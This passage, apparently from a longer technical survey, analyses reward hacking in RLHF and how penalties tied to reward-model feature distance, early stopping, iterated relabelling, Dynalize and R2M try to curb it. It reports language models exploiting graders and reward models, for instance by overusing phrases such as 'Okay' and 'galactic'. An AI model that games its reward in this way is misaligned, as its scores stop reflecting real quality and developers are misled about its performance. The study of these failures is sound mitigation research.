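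Yet both penalties did restrain their policies, so the linear case must leave out something important. For one, it omits the bounds on real features, which would stop a weakly penalized policy at the edge of the available region. It also omits the fact that training stops after a limited number of small steps.

Nonlinear heads can also soften the threshold. Suppose the reward at distance k along the best direction is 4(1 − e^(−k/2)), which starts with a slope of 2 and levels off at 4. The slope falls to γ at the optimal distance, which is 6.0 at γ = 0.1, 4.6 at γ = 0.2, 1.4 at γ = 1 and zero from γ = 2 upward. The distance therefore shrinks gradually as γ rises, even with an unsquared penalty. But a nonlinear head can instead make the reward climb faster at larger distances, and then a penalty strong enough to prevent small moves may be too weak to prevent large ones.

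### What the penalized runs show

In their gold-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the average uncertainty of the policy's answers rose substantially under PPO and stayed stable under AdvPO. They tuned b partly for this stability, so the better evidence is that gold reward stayed high. This shows that the penalty helped the policy, but not that the uncertainty still identified the remaining errors. Showing that would require the correlation between uncertainty and reward gap within the AdvPO runs, but they report this correlation only for PPO.

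Miao and colleagues also found that MOP stayed low when they trained with IBL. IBL penalizes the same distance that MOP measures, so a low MOP mainly confirms that the optimizer reduced the penalty.

GPT-4's comparisons with the SFT model are a more independent check. Policies trained against a standard reward model did worse in these comparisons late in training. With InfoRM alone, the decline disappeared on helpfulness prompts but partly remained on harmlessness prompts, and adding IBL made those runs more stable. GPT-4 also labeled fewer answers as hacked. The penalty therefore seems to have prevented real damage, at least the conspicuous kind that GPT-4 can recognize.

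### Whether a low distance still means a low error

A low distance is evidence of a sound score only if overrated answers are less likely than good ones to have a low distance. In the opening example, an answer's chance of being overrated fell from 50% to 5% if its distance was under the threshold. Suppose training with a penalty brings 99% of the good answers and 98% of the overrated ones under the threshold. Being under it then leaves the chance at about 50%. The penalty is meant to make overrated answers rarer, and it may have done so, but we can't tell from the distance whether it has.

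A high distance is still informative. If the average distance climbs despite the penalty, the policy is finding rewards large enough to outweigh the penalty, and a developer should check those rewards first.

Another reason for caution is that, in the linear case, a stronger squared penalty reduces the reward error only by reducing the gain in gold reward in the same proportion. Suppose the gold reward has variance 3 over the reference answers and the reward error is independent with variance 1. The proxy reward then has variance 4, so s = 2. For each unit of distance along the best direction, the proxy rises by 2, the gold reward by 1.5 and the error by 0.5. A quarter of the proxy's gain is therefore error, however short the penalty makes the move.

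Gold reward never declines in this example, as in Gao and colleagues' argument with normal noise. A distance penalty helps only if errors grow faster than real gains as the policy's distance increases. Real reward models may well meet this condition, but a low distance at the end of a penalized run doesn't show that they do.

### Stopping and tuning with an outlier measure

A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the distance out of the training objective. In their early-stopping experiment, Miao and colleagues trained the policy against a standard reward model and used InfoRM only to calculate MOP. Training did not reward the policy for keeping MOP low, so a rise in MOP could be interpreted as it had been in earlier runs.

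Choosing when to stop selects for a low MOP, but only weakly. In a run of 1,500 steps with a checkpoint every 100, as in the AdvPO experiments, a stopping rule picks one of 15 policies, while a penalty affects all 1,500 updates.

Tuning β and γ by MOP is also a weak form of selection, since it compares only a few settings. MOP can show that a penalty is too weak but not that it is too strong, because a policy that had learned nothing would also score very well on it. MOP stayed low at every tested value of 0.1 or more, and the team recommended 0.1 to leave the policy room to improve.

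### The cost of preventing real improvement

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows this cost with a KL penalty. During reinforcement learning, a language model learned to exploit the program that graded its answers, and its hacking rate reached 49.8% without regularization. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The penalty helped mostly by preventing the policy from changing in useful ways.

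A distance penalty can also suppress improvements. In the linear example, a γ of 2.1 removes all the reward error but also gives up 1.5 points of gold reward for every unit of distance. IBL avoided this at γ = 0.1, since its policies did better than those trained without a penalty. Developers could check for it by asking people to compare answers that the distance flags with SFT answers to the same prompts. If the flagged answers often win, the penalty is suppressing improvements.

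### Choosing the reference answers

Whether a given γ restrains the policy can depend on the reference answers. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit of length, and the standard deviation of length is 1 among the SFT answers and 3 in the preference data. Then s is 1 with the SFT reference and 3 with the preference data. Under the linear analysis with γ = 2, a policy penalized for distance from the SFT answers should keep its usual length, while one penalized for distance from the preference data should write longer and longer answers.

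Preference data are the natural choice for estimating reward error, but the mean of their answers is a poor target for a policy because annotators rejected half of them. AdvPO avoids this problem by using separate reference answers, which were the chosen answers in the gold-model experiment. Zhang and colleagues attribute AdvPO's larger gains on TL;DR to the better quality of TL;DR's reference answers, since those in Anthropic HH vary more.

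SFT answers are easy to produce for any prompt, but they help show where the reward model is reliable only if the preference data contain similar answers. The policy's answers can also be far from the SFT answers because they are better.

Developers could also calculate the reference mean and covariance from the policy's own recent answers. If they keep updating the reference this way, the distance measures only recent change. It can stay small while the policy drifts a long way, even though the reward model has not been trained on the new answers. In AdvPO, adding unlabeled answers to M would lower U without reducing any error in the head. New answers belong in the reference only after people have compared them and the reward model has trained on the comparisons.

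Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this cycle of relabeling and retraining, but without a feature distance. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labeled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against that proxy.

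In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even beyond that point. Training each proxy on data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data, which suggests that a refreshed reference should also keep its older answers. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

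Restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Refreshing the reward model and its reference may therefore not be enough to correct a policy that has already overoptimized.

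### Correcting the failures already found

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried a more targeted refresh. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counselor's next reply and collected the habits it had learned for exploiting the reward model. They then added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred answer was a high-scoring reply without these habits. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained against the new reward model still overoptimized, mostly through habits other than the ones they had collected.

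The team's own remedy, Dynalize, updates the penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may write a rule against a bad habit that the reward model seems to favor. A second language model checks every answer, and each violation costs 0.5 points. A rule expires when no answer triggers it. The table gives scores on outside benchmarks that a language model judges:

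| Task and training | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, reward alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

These results favor a detector that changes with the policy over a fixed one, although Dynalize works on text and Baldo and colleagues didn't compare it with a feature distance. Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared in the answers, so the team suggests looking for earlier signs in the model's internal representations.

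Some of the habits would be hard to detect with any measure of single answers. With the reward alone, about 60% of the counselor's replies began with "Okay", and nearly all of the stories contained the word "galactic". A single reply that begins with "Okay" is ordinary, and the problem is visible only across many replies. A test of the policy's average features, like the difference g in AdvPO, is therefore more likely to detect it than a distance computed for each answer.

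### A reward model that follows the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, from January 2026, replaces the fixed reward model with one that adapts during training. Its method, R2M, combines the reward model's hidden state for an answer with the policy's hidden states for the same answer, and gradually gives the policy's states more weight. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a new preference pair and retrains only the scoring head and the layer that reads the policy's states. An extra loss term widens score differences when a group of answers has become too similar.

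Adding R2M to RLOO improved win rates on two benchmarks. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. On TL;DR, with a smaller policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Retraining the head without the policy's states gave 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 66.9% on TL;DR, so the states seem to help. But feeding them to a reward model that had not been trained to use them lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 24.4%.

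R2M gets its new labels from its own scores, so it receives no outside information about quality. If it scores a bad answer high enough to rank it first, the next update treats that answer as a good example. Even so, accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from the original reward model's 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. Policies trained with R2M also moved farther from their starting point than those trained with plain RLOO, and still produced better answers. But the experiments did not track a gold reward over a long run, so they don't show whether R2M prevents the eventual decline in gold reward or only delays it.

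R2M has no reference distribution and does not flag individual scores as untrustworthy. Developers who use it could still keep a frozen copy of the original reward model and measure feature distance in that copy, without adding that distance to the reward.
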